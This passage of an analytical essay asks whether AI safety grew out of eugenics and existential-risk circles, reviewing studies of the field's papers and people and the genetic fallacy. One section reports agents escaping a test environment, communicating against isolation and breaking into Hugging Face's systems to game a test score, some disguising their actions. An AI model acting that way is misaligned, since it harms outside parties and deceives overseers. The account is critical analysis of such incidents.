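The email is direct evidence that the man who later defined existential risk once held, or at least enjoyed stating, a racist belief that first-wave eugenicists also held, but it proposes nothing about who should have children. His apology disappointed many readers because he declined to answer the question about genes, and it was strange to stay neutral on that after such an email. Torres also says that several leading longtermists have cited Charles Murray's work approvingly. Murray co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, which suggested that genes might explain part of the gap in average IQ between black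 and white Americans.

More recent evidence comes from a conference at a Berkeley venue that Habryka helps to run. *The Guardian* reported in June 2024 that people there had included a self-described "liberal eugenicist" and speakers with racist and misogynist connections. The organisers evidently considered such people acceptable to invite. It would take a survey to show how many rationalists agree with these guests.

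### Does it matter that enhancement is voluntary?

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the best evidence for a belief shared with the eugenicists. In one chapter, he considers making smarter humans by embryo selection, in which a couple using IVF creates several embryos and implants the one with the most promising genes. If the embryos' genetic potential for IQ varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, choosing the best of ten would add about 11.5 points on average, because the best of ten draws from a bell curve is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best of two would add about 4 points, and the best of a hundred about 19. These figures assume a genetic test far more accurate than any that existed at the time.

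Bostrom then described how scientists might go further by growing sperm and eggs from the chosen embryos, combining them and selecting again. They could repeat the cycle many times without waiting for anyone to grow up. This is selective breeding for intelligence. He expected AI to reach superintelligence sooner, but he thought smarter people would be better at working out how to control it.

Transhumanists defend such ideas by distinguishing them from what governments did in the twentieth century. California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people, many of whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded", and didn't repeal its sterilisation law until 1979. The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses the term "liberal eugenics" for a policy that lets parents choose their children's genes without state interference. *‘More evolved than you’*, a study of spiritual ideas about evolution, finds that transhumanists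 have mostly favoured voluntary enhancement since the 1970s. It considers forced sterilisation more illiberal than even the psychologist Timothy Leary's plan for 5,000 genetically superior people to found a space colony.

In their 2006 paper, Bostrom and Ord made a further argument, which they called the reversal test. Someone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad should say whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level is the best one. Otherwise they may just prefer what they are used to. Parents already try to raise their children's abilities with schools and good food, and few people call that eugenics.

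Torres replies that a liberal programme would in practice become "very illiberal". The usual reasoning is that choices about children are competitive. Once many parents select for intelligence, those who refuse will fear that their children can't get into universities or find jobs, and insurers may ask why they should pay for a disability that a test could have prevented. Even without a law forcing them, most people could find it too hard to refuse. Some transhumanists do want the state involved. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, has campaigned to redesign the genome to make people happy all their lives, and *‘More evolved than you’* describes some proposals for state-sponsored enhancement as potentially coercive.

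The defence that enhancement would be voluntary is also weaker than the defenders suppose, because much of the old eugenics was voluntary too. Galton hoped to persuade gifted people to marry early, and Muller's sperm banks would have forced no one. Like the compulsory schemes, these ranked human beings by the worth of their traits. Yudkowsky came close to such a ranking when he wondered whether people should have ordinary children once they could have enhanced ones. He compared having an ordinary child in that situation to deliberately having a disabled one, and used an offensive word for disability. Disabled people have good reason to object to that comparison even if no government ever acts on it.

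Consent still matters a great deal morally. The old eugenics is notorious because officials locked people up and sterilised them without their consent, and nobody has pointed to a proposal from an AI safety institute to do anything similar. On the evidence, some of the field's founders shared the eugenicists' interest in breeding for intelligence and a few shared their racial beliefs, but most of them defended parental choice as policy.

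Torres also responds that creating posthumans to replace our species would be "digital eugenics", and about the most extreme kind imaginable. This uses the word far more broadly than usual. Eugenicists wanted to decide which humans would have children, while an AI company that caused human extinction would be guilty of something much worse and quite different. The charge can apply to AI safety only in this broader sense, because most of the field's research has nothing to do with genes or reproduction.

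Other writers have nonetheless taken up the charge. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a survey of the dispute between AI ethics and AI alignment, reports that some ethicists trace all concerns about alignment to eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), a paper about anti-Blackness in AI safety, adopts Gebru and Torres's account and adds that the movement relies on early eugenicists' ideas about IQ. Parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities are obsessed with IQ, as PELTIV shows. But a researcher doesn't have to rank people against each other to worry about a machine that outperforms everyone. In 1960, Wiener worried about a checkers program that could beat its programmer, and his argument did not depend on how clever the programmer was.

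## What studies of the field's papers and people show

Founders, donors and famous papers can show where AI safety began, but they are a small part of the field today. Since 2023 several teams have studied what researchers across the wider field write about, whom they write with and how they entered it. The results seem to contradict each other. One study finds a close-knit community built around existential risk, while another finds mostly engineers who want software to handle bad data.

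### A community with its own institutions

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues at Princeton studied how people in AI safety build and maintain a community. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, came out in 2024 in *First Monday*, which also published Gebru and Torres's paper that year. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. When Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, announced a talk on the research, it described these ideas as "foundational to this new field".

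Ahmed and colleagues studied four sites where this community does its work:

- Online community-building, which includes web forums and career advice.
- AI forecasting, where members estimate what AI will be able to do and when.
- Research papers, which turn moral worries into technical problems.
- Prize competitions, which reward people for working on questions the organisers have chosen.

The sites reinforce each other. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and chooses a career to reduce the risks of AI. The student ends up building language models at a technology company and reading safety papers posted on the same forums. The student realises that the community that influenced these decisions also increasingly shapes how the technology industry, universities, the media and policymakers think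 about AI.

This is a qualitative study, so it has no statistical sample or percentages. Its main weakness for this question is that Ahmed and colleagues chose sites where they knew the community was active and deliberately left out parallel communities, so they would have found much the same culture whether it made up 90% of AI safety or 5%. The study is good evidence that people inspired by existential risk have built a community that recruits and trains its successors, but it can't show how much of the field that community makes up.

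Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* summarises the study and traces the same culture to both cybernetics and transhumanism. If that is right, even the people most worried about extinction are intellectual descendants of Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics.

### What the journals contain

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, instead reviewed published papers to find out which risks safety researchers address and what remedies they propose. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large indexes of academic literature, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with any word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following the references of 11 influential papers. After removing papers that were off topic, gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, they had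 383.

They sorted these papers into eight types of risk, listed here from the most common to the least:

| Type of risk | What the papers deal with |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Systems that fail on mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data |
| Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings nobody can inspect, and leaks of private data |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements and poor modelling choices |
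| Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | Learning agents that try dangerous actions |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs designed to fool a system, and poisoned training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction, and existential risk itself |

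The only category that explicitly includes existential risk comes last, though papers in other categories may also relate to it. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put "mesa-optimization" under lack of control enforcement. In mesa-optimization, a trained system develops an optimiser with its own goal, and people worried about extinction did much of the early work on the idea. Still, the most common kind of paper is about a problem such as training a classifier on badly labelled examples.

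The search terms, such as "robust", explain part of this. Statisticians and engineers call a method robust when a few bad data points don't spoil it, and they used the word this way long before superintelligence was a concern. The review also leaves out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site for alignment research, and it includes few preprints, the form in which much of the existential risk community publishes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these limits. They also added keywords to the papers by hand, which involves some judgement.

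They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. This is a fair description of the 383 papers, but the historical claim needs more support, because two fields can work on similar problems without one having come from the other. Their own list of 11 influential papers also complicates the conclusion, because people close to the existential risk institutes are much better represented on it than in the literature as a whole. The list includes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on AI debate by Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving, and the research priorities that Stuart Russell wrote with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. Other papers on the list, such as a survey of methods for making a model forget data, have no obvious connection with those institutes.

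### How the sampling rule decides the answer

An invented example shows how two careful studies of the same field could reach opposite conclusions. Suppose AI safety researchers produce 1,000 pieces of work in a year, 700 by engineers and 300 by members of the existential risk community. Engineers publish 80% of their work in indexed journals and conferences, and 5% on the forums or in reports of grant-funded projects. The existential risk community publishes 20% of its work in those journals and conferences, and 80% on the forums or in project reports. For simplicity, no work appears in both places.

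| | All work | Found by searching journals | Found by following forums and grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 700 | 560 | 35 |
| Existential risk community | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Community's share | 30% | 10% | 87% |

In this example, a researcher who searches the journals finds 620 pieces and concludes that existential risk is a minor interest, while one who follows the forums and grants finds 275 and concludes that it is almost the whole field. Both count correctly. Pooling the two samples puts existential risk's share at 34%. This is close to the true share only because each group's work is about equally easy to find once both places are searched. Nobody knows whether that holds for the real field.

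The example also assumes that the 700 engineering papers count as AI safety. Most of them don't under the narrow sense of the term, so the community's share approaches 100% by definition. Safety researchers often use the narrow sense, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, so a study that samples people by what they call themselves will tend towards that higher share.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) changed the rule for selecting papers. It kept the 383 papers from the same two researchers' first study and added 1,397 more, mostly from a list of 35 organisations and other sources. The list includes MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but also Google Research, Meta and the policy institute RAND. The new papers make up 78% of the enlarged collection. Misspecification has replaced noise and outliers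 as the largest category, and the discussion of monitoring now prominently features "instrumental goals", the idea behind Bostrom's claim that almost any machine would seek resources.

The comparison is imperfect because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also revised their categories and allowed each paper up to three. One person classified all the papers, using only titles and abstracts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also report that words about catastrophic risk distinguish the safety papers from a matching set on AI ethics. This is suggestive, but "catastrophic forgetting" is an ordinary technical term for a network losing old skills as it learns new ones, and counting single words doesn't separate that use of "catastrophic" from references to catastrophic risk.

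### Who works with whom

If AI safety came largely from one community, it might still be socially separate from the study of bias and fairness, which came from others. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured that separation through co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Tests showed that the keywords let in many irrelevant papers, so they had a language model check each paper, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

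Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one side. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The total is higher than either because a collaboration between the two sides counts against both groups when they are measured separately, but only once in the total. Out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each.

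The same calculation has no category for people who work on both sides. Roytburg and Miller's network included 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had a mixed record. The calculation must either leave these authors out or assign each of them to a side. If it leaves them out, the 83.1% covers only the specialists and omits the half of the network most likely to connect them.

Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Most large networks depend on a few hubs, however, and when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. They also report that removing the 100 best-connected authors eliminates these paths, but the same happens in the shuffled network. The concentration is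 therefore mostly a feature of how AI researchers collaborate in general.

Their measure of distance gives a more mixed result than the word "schism" suggests. Chains of five or fewer co-authorships connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, clearly fewer than the 21.5% expected if researchers were labelled at random. Such chains connect 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are, on average, slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. Safety researchers are more closely connected among themselves than ethics researchers are, which fits what Ahmed and colleagues found on the forums.

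None of this measures whether AI safety grew out of existential risk studies. The safety keywords include "existential risk", but also "jailbreaking", "interpretability" and "validation", so someone who works only on stopping chatbots from giving rude answers could count as a pure safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but only as background. Their data start in 2020, long after the field was founded, and leave out journals and preprints.

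AI safety and AI ethics may be getting closer in subject matter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the abstracts of safety papers have become more like those of ethics papers over the years, mostly because the safety abstracts have changed. But they warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike.

In their August 2026 survey, Bo and colleagues asked researchers in the field about research on human subjects, such as interviews and experiments with users. Of the 93 people who answered, 32 did technical work, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on philosophy or ethical theory. All four groups wanted more human-subjects research than they were doing, and lack of time was the greatest obstacle. Technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines. For a serious risk that already exists, the social researchers rated human-subjects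 methods 0.74 points more useful than the alternatives on a five-point scale, while technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points more useful.

Bo and colleagues also asked the experts about four dangers, including biased decisions in courts and hospitals and human extinction caused by misaligned AI. The experts rated both as high risks, though they thought extinction much less likely to have started happening (an average of 1.26, against 3.07 for biased decisions). Ratings of extinction risk did not differ significantly between disciplines. If technical research were still mainly a branch of existential risk studies, one would expect technical researchers to be noticeably more worried about extinction than people who study discrimination. Perhaps it isn't, or perhaps the worry has spread to the other disciplines.

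The sample is too small and unusual to decide between these. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together, so people unwilling to engage with the other field probably stayed away. More than 90% of participants worked in North America or Europe, and few worked in industry. One governance researcher still felt that safety dominated the conference, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

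### How many people, and how they arrive

Estimates of the field's size also depend on the sampling rule. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts the staff of organisations that work on AI safety. It estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy (the latter at 45 organisations), up from 300 and 100 in 2022. If growth has continued at a similar pace, the total would now be roughly 1,300 to 1,500.

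Roytburg and Miller's collection contains 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, several times the forum post's total. Most appear once, and only 1,233 have two or more papers. That number is close to the forum post's total, but the two lists need not contain the same people. The forum post counts jobs at organisations that identify with the cause, while the conference data include anyone who published on a relevant problem, even a doctoral student who wrote one paper about robustness and then moved on.

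People who want one of those jobs usually get in through a fellowship. The best known, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years, and that getting in is now almost as hard as getting into Harvard. MATS says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations. Much of the money for such programmes comes from donors close to effective altruism. *AI safety undervalues founders*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that effective altruism and rationalism are "the movements that popularized AI safety".

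According to Transformer, many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field. This is strong evidence for the critics' account of the older generation, but it is less clear that the account fits people now applying to join the field. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, says safety has become a "super, super hot topic" in ordinary computer science departments. A student who applies to MATS in 2026 may have read *Superintelligence* at 17, or may simply want an interesting job. The community's mentors could still pass on its priorities to a student who came for the job.

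The community has also made itself hard to enter from outside. To join the AI Alignment Forum, an author has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, usually by posting on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. Alex Altair, who recently hired for a small research team, told Transformer that it's "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows. David Krueger once asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. A common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

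Such habits save time, which matters to people who think they have little left, but they also mean that fewer sceptics read the work. Transformer describes a paper on "scheming", the term for AI systems secretly pursuing their own aims. Its authors fear that the field may repeat a mistake of the 1970s, when researchers who hoped apes could learn language saw more in the animals' behaviour than was there. They take scheming seriously, but they point out that a small group of researchers who already expected it, and who often write together, wrote most of the papers reporting it.

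The magazine Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has given over $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Its article is journalism based on interviews and examples, and it does not measure how insular AI safety is compared with other young fields. But a publication with that funder has little reason to exaggerate the field's insularity.

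### What would measure descent directly

The studies describe what the field contains and how its members behave. A researcher would need three other kinds of data to find out where the field came from.

A dataset of founders would list everyone who started an AI safety organisation or research group, when they started it and what they had done before. If the critics are right, most of the early founders had already taken part in existential risk institutes, transhumanist societies or the related mailing lists. The share of such founders in later years would show how long the connection lasted. The dataset would have to include university groups in robotics and security, or the sampling problem would return.

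Data on funders would show what fraction of safety research each kind of funder paid for each year. Foundation grants are fairly easy to find, but the salaries that Google or a state university paid to people working on robustness are harder to find. Leaving those salaries out would make the existential risk donors look more important than they were.

Citations could show where the field's ideas came from. A study could take a large random sample of recent safety papers, follow their references back through several generations, and count how often they lead to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and how often to control theory, statistics or computer security. Insularity would distort the result. Transformer reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers from AI safety "reinvent" existing methods, and people who reinvent a method don't cite its inventor. The count would also miss influences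 that conference papers don't cite, such as Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

None of the studies has combined the available records to test the claim about origins. Longterm Wiki's *Tools & Platforms* lists AI Watch, a database in which Issa Rice tracks the field's organisations, people, funding and publications, and chronologies record many of the larger grants. Roytburg and Miller rejected citations as too noisy a sign of influence, which was reasonable for studying collaboration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded how often others cited the 383 papers in their study, but did not trace the papers' own sources, and in 2026 they left funding and the sociology of the two communities to others.

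A survey could cheaply fill some of the gaps by asking a random sample of authors what first drew them to the subject and whose work they had read by then. Bo and colleagues asked 93 experts about their training, their methods and the risk of extinction, but not about what first drew them to the subject.

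## What a field's origins show about its claims

If somebody ran that survey and found that nearly every safety researcher had come to the subject through Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the critics would be mostly right about the field's history. They would still need another argument to show that the researchers are wrong about AI, because people with bad motives or odd hopes are sometimes right.

Philosophers call it a genetic fallacy (from "genesis", not "genes") to reject a claim only because of where it came from. The geneticist Hermann Muller, for example, supported eugenics and also showed that radiation causes mutations. People who reject his eugenics can still accept his finding, because other geneticists could irradiate flies and count the mutants themselves.

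Journalists sometimes come close to this fallacy when they write about AI. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public debates risk, quotes a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". A reader could check the first criticism by looking for evidence of the risk, but the second only describes where the idea came from.

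### From a history of ideas to a verdict

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker attacks Silicon Valley's hopes for AI and space. A description of the book on the site BookBrowse says these ideas "come from a jumbled mix of shallow futurism and racist pseudoscience", which by itself is an argument from origin. According to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, Becker also argues that the vision is implausible and morally fraught. Both of those claims could be true regardless of who first had the ideas.

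The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) moves from history to judgement more quickly in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, his review of Becker's book for *Lawfare*. He compares believers in AGI to the alchemists who persuaded the emperor Rudolf II to waste his realm's money on the Philosopher's Stone. He follows the idea of the Singularity from Vernor Vinge through Kurzweil and Yudkowsky to Washington, where, he says, prominent people in the Biden administration expected something like it soon. He says this expectation was the main reason America denied China its best chips. Farrell concludes that current debates rest on "speculative depictions of speculative futures" that people worked out long before anyone built the models.

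The comparison with alchemy assumes what Farrell needs to prove. People now think the alchemists were foolish because chemists later showed that their methods could not make gold, not because the alchemists wanted to live forever. The review's only comparable evidence on whether the AI warnings are true is one sentence, in which Farrell reports that he, his colleagues and most members of a leading AI association doubted that current methods would soon produce self-improving AGI. Farrell (2026) republished the review in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* in October 2026, still calling the book "great". AI systems had changed a good deal by then, so the sentence would have been worth reconsidering.

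Farrell grants that the visions are "not inherently stupid". He recalls Max Weber's theory that Calvinists' fear of damnation helped create modern capitalism, and suggests that the hope of eternal life may similarly have helped create today's AI models. If so, a strange belief helped produce working models, and people now have to judge the models themselves.

Becker also aims his best arguments mainly at the utopia. He thinks physical limits rule out endless growth in space. If he is right, Bostrom's calculations about the Virgo Supercluster are much less persuasive, but someone who expects humans never to leave the solar system can still worry about losing control of an AI system on Earth.

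### When an origin is evidence

The origin of a belief matters if people would have arrived at it whether or not it was true. A stopped clock is sometimes right, but nobody can learn the time from it. Critics can object on the same grounds to a community that recruits people who already fear AI and then cites their agreement as evidence.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes:

P(danger | warning) = P(warning | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(warning)

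Here P(danger) is how likely someone thought the danger was before hearing the warning, and P(warning | danger) is the chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real. P(warning) is the overall chance of hearing it, whether or not the danger is real.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of AI system would resist being switched off, and a community of worried people says that it would. There is a 95% chance they would say so if it were true, and a 90% chance they would say so if it were false. Their warning should barely change the reader's estimate, which rises to 0.95 × 0.1 ÷ (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 10.5%.

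Now suppose someone publishes an experiment that anyone with access to the system can repeat. The experiment shows resistance 80% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it isn't, and outsiders who run it get the same result as the community. The estimate rises to 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9), or 64%. All these figures are invented, as are those in the middle row below, which describes a community that pays some attention to the facts.

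| What the reader learns | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A community warns, almost whatever the facts | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| A community warns, partly because of the facts | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| An experiment that outsiders can repeat shows the danger | 80% | 5% | 64% |

Even the worst witness in the table leaves the estimate at about 10%, where it started. Discrediting a community removes a reason to believe its warning but doesn't show that the warning is false. To lower the estimate below 10%, critics would have to show that the community is more likely to warn of false dangers than real ones, or present evidence that the system is safe.

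The real community probably belongs near the middle row. Its insularity counts against it, and so does the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. But Yudkowsky kept the same transhumanist hopes while he changed his mind about whether superintelligence would save or kill everyone, so those hopes alone can't have produced the warning.

The arithmetic also shows why it matters who learned from whom. If two people of the middle kind reach the same conclusion separately, the reader's estimate rises to 50%, but it stays at 25% if the second is only repeating the first.

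### Warnings from machine learning

The neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known people to warn of extinction without having come from the existential risk institutes. In May 2023 Hinton announced that he was leaving Google. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) attributes his decision to concern about the damage AI could do. Bengio published an article on catastrophic risk from AI the same year and has written about systems that "go rogue" by pursuing their own goals.

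Their warnings are stronger evidence than warnings from two more transhumanists would be. They had spent their careers on this technology and had little to gain by calling it dangerous, so they were less likely to do so if they saw no danger. But they may not have formed their views entirely independently. Both had years to read the institutes' arguments, and Gebru thinks Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute persuaded Bengio.

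Other experts with similar training disagree with them. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told *El País* in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". Knowing how to build a neural network is not enough to predict what a much more powerful one would do.

In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, the researcher Sebastian Benthall (2026) assesses risk without mentioning anyone's intellectual origins. He breaks a risk down into a hazard, the things exposed to it and their vulnerability, and multiplies the three. He argues that if someone uses AI to design a virus, the hazard is the virus, which someone would eventually have designed without AI, so governments should spend more on public health and worry less about AI in particular. Whether such a virus is possible is a question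 for biologists, and AI researchers have not answered it.

This is a much better objection than one based on the field's origins, but it has a gap. If AI makes a virus cheaper to design, more people can try, and they can try before the defences are ready. Benthall recognises that Hinton instead fears AI systems that dominate people for their own ends. Hinton had told the BBC that morning that anyone who wondered how it felt not to be the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken". Benthall replies that such a system would need energy and components, and asks who would pay for them.

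### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to attack anybody.

It matters that Hugging Face reported the intrusion before it knew which model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous system that reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company's security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had got out of a test environment where OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, with their usual refusals reduced.

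OpenAI then let in outside investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They were trying to cheat on their test, and most seem to have wanted to find out how the scoring worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. An agent disguised what it was doing in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

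Bostrom argued that software built to pursue a fixed goal would seek power as a means to that goal, whatever it was. Grba objected in 2025 that such software has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require that it does. The July agents did something like what Bostrom described, on a small scale. They adopted the goal of getting into Hugging Face, which nobody had given them, because it might help them pass a test.

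The incident is strong evidence for one step in the argument, that capable systems may pursue a goal in harmful ways that their developers did not intend. Bostrom's participation in a mailing list does not affect the strength of that evidence. The incident falls far short of showing that AI will cause extinction, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards, the agents were pursuing a test score, and Hugging Face caught them.

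Critics can reply that some of the investigators come from the community whose warnings are in question. One of the three came from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, and the other two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Of the two from METR, Ajeya Cotra had spent years at Open Philanthropy, and Hjalmar Wijk had been a summer fellow at both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and had agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

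The reply casts some doubt on the parts of the story that depend on the investigators' interpretation, such as what the agents wanted, but very little on the break-in itself. Hugging Face had detected and logged the attack before anyone from METR was involved, and OpenAI admitted responsibility even though doing so was embarrassing. CrowdStrike, a security firm with no obvious stake in the debate about extinction, was also helping OpenAI check what the models had done.

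People in the community also drew conclusions that go well beyond the logs. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay, Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She also listed five things she had got wrong beforehand, such as assuming that the agents' goal was to steal the answers. The list suggests that the evidence changed her account, though most of her surprises made the incident look worse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the findings "exactly what has been predicted". That is broadly fair, but the prediction also came from outside the community. In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned of machines that win by the rules of a game while defeating its purpose.

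An article in a Stanford student newspaper shows that people can still argue from origins despite such evidence. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, accuses effective altruists of using the break-in and an open letter signed by 1,300 employees of AI companies to gain influence. Wang traces the letter's organisers to effective altruism through past jobs, donations and accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum. These links mostly suggest that people knew each other, which is weak evidence of a plan. Even if effective altruists did exploit the break-in, that wouldn't show it was invented, and Wang doesn't dispute that it happened.

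### Which harms get studied

The critics have a stronger argument that avoids the genetic fallacy. A field's founders can influence which questions it asks, so the field may answer all of them correctly and still ignore harms that matter just as much. This argument needs evidence about what the field leaves out. *Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 paper on anti-Blackness by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, provides some.

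Silva and Oduro looked first at the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies, which name dangerous abilities and commit the company to act if a model acquires them. They read the frameworks compared in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review whose first author is Bengio. They found that the frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no threshold for discrimination. Under a framework without one, a company could discover that its model systematically disadvantages Black applicants for housing and not be required to act.

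NVIDIA and Cohere were the two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. The other companies may test for discrimination under another policy, but because their frameworks omit it, it can't stop a release in the way that a model's ability to make weapons can.

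Silva and Oduro separately collected 69,344 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025, dropped 54 without a usable abstract, and had a language model sort the remaining 69,290 by title and abstract. It classed 2,182 as safety and 4,226 as ethics. Only 8 of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts.

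Part of this follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrow definition of safety, close to the one in the companies' frameworks, and normally counted research on social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge the problem, and also checked which words each abstract used for racial harm, regardless of how it was classified. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 used safety vocabulary to describe the harm. A second language model's labels matched the first's well on race and social harm, but only moderately on which papers were really concerned with safety or ethics.

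Their most telling examples are about tools that safety researchers use. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and methods of training models to behave well, harmed speakers of African American English. The papers presented these findings as ethics research, so a safety researcher who reads only safety papers could keep improving a filter without learning that it harms these speakers.

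*Whose Safety?* attributes the omission to the field's roots in eugenics, but the counts can't establish a cause. Silva and Oduro coded race only in safety and ethics papers, so their data can't show whether safety researchers neglect it more than machine learning researchers in general. Specialization may also explain much of the omission, because people who wanted to study racial bias already had conferences for it.

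Research on controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk came to just 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety total, fewer than one would expect if the founders' fears had dictated the agenda. However, the count of conference papers leaves out work that the community publishes on its own forums, and some of the 761 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, were probably influenced by those fears.

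Silva and Oduro also quote people who rank extinction above other harms. Tegmark said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton, asked about Gebru's warnings, called replacement by a smarter intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Hinton did not have a career in transhumanism, so this ranking can't come purely from the Extropians. The ranking also doesn't justify neglecting other harms, because a risk that would be worse if it happened may still be less likely, or harder to reduce, than a harm that is already happening.

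### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics often add that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harms AI causes now. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, broke this argument into premises and found its causal links weak. For example, critics say that talk of existential risk brought hype and investment. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the concern about extinction.

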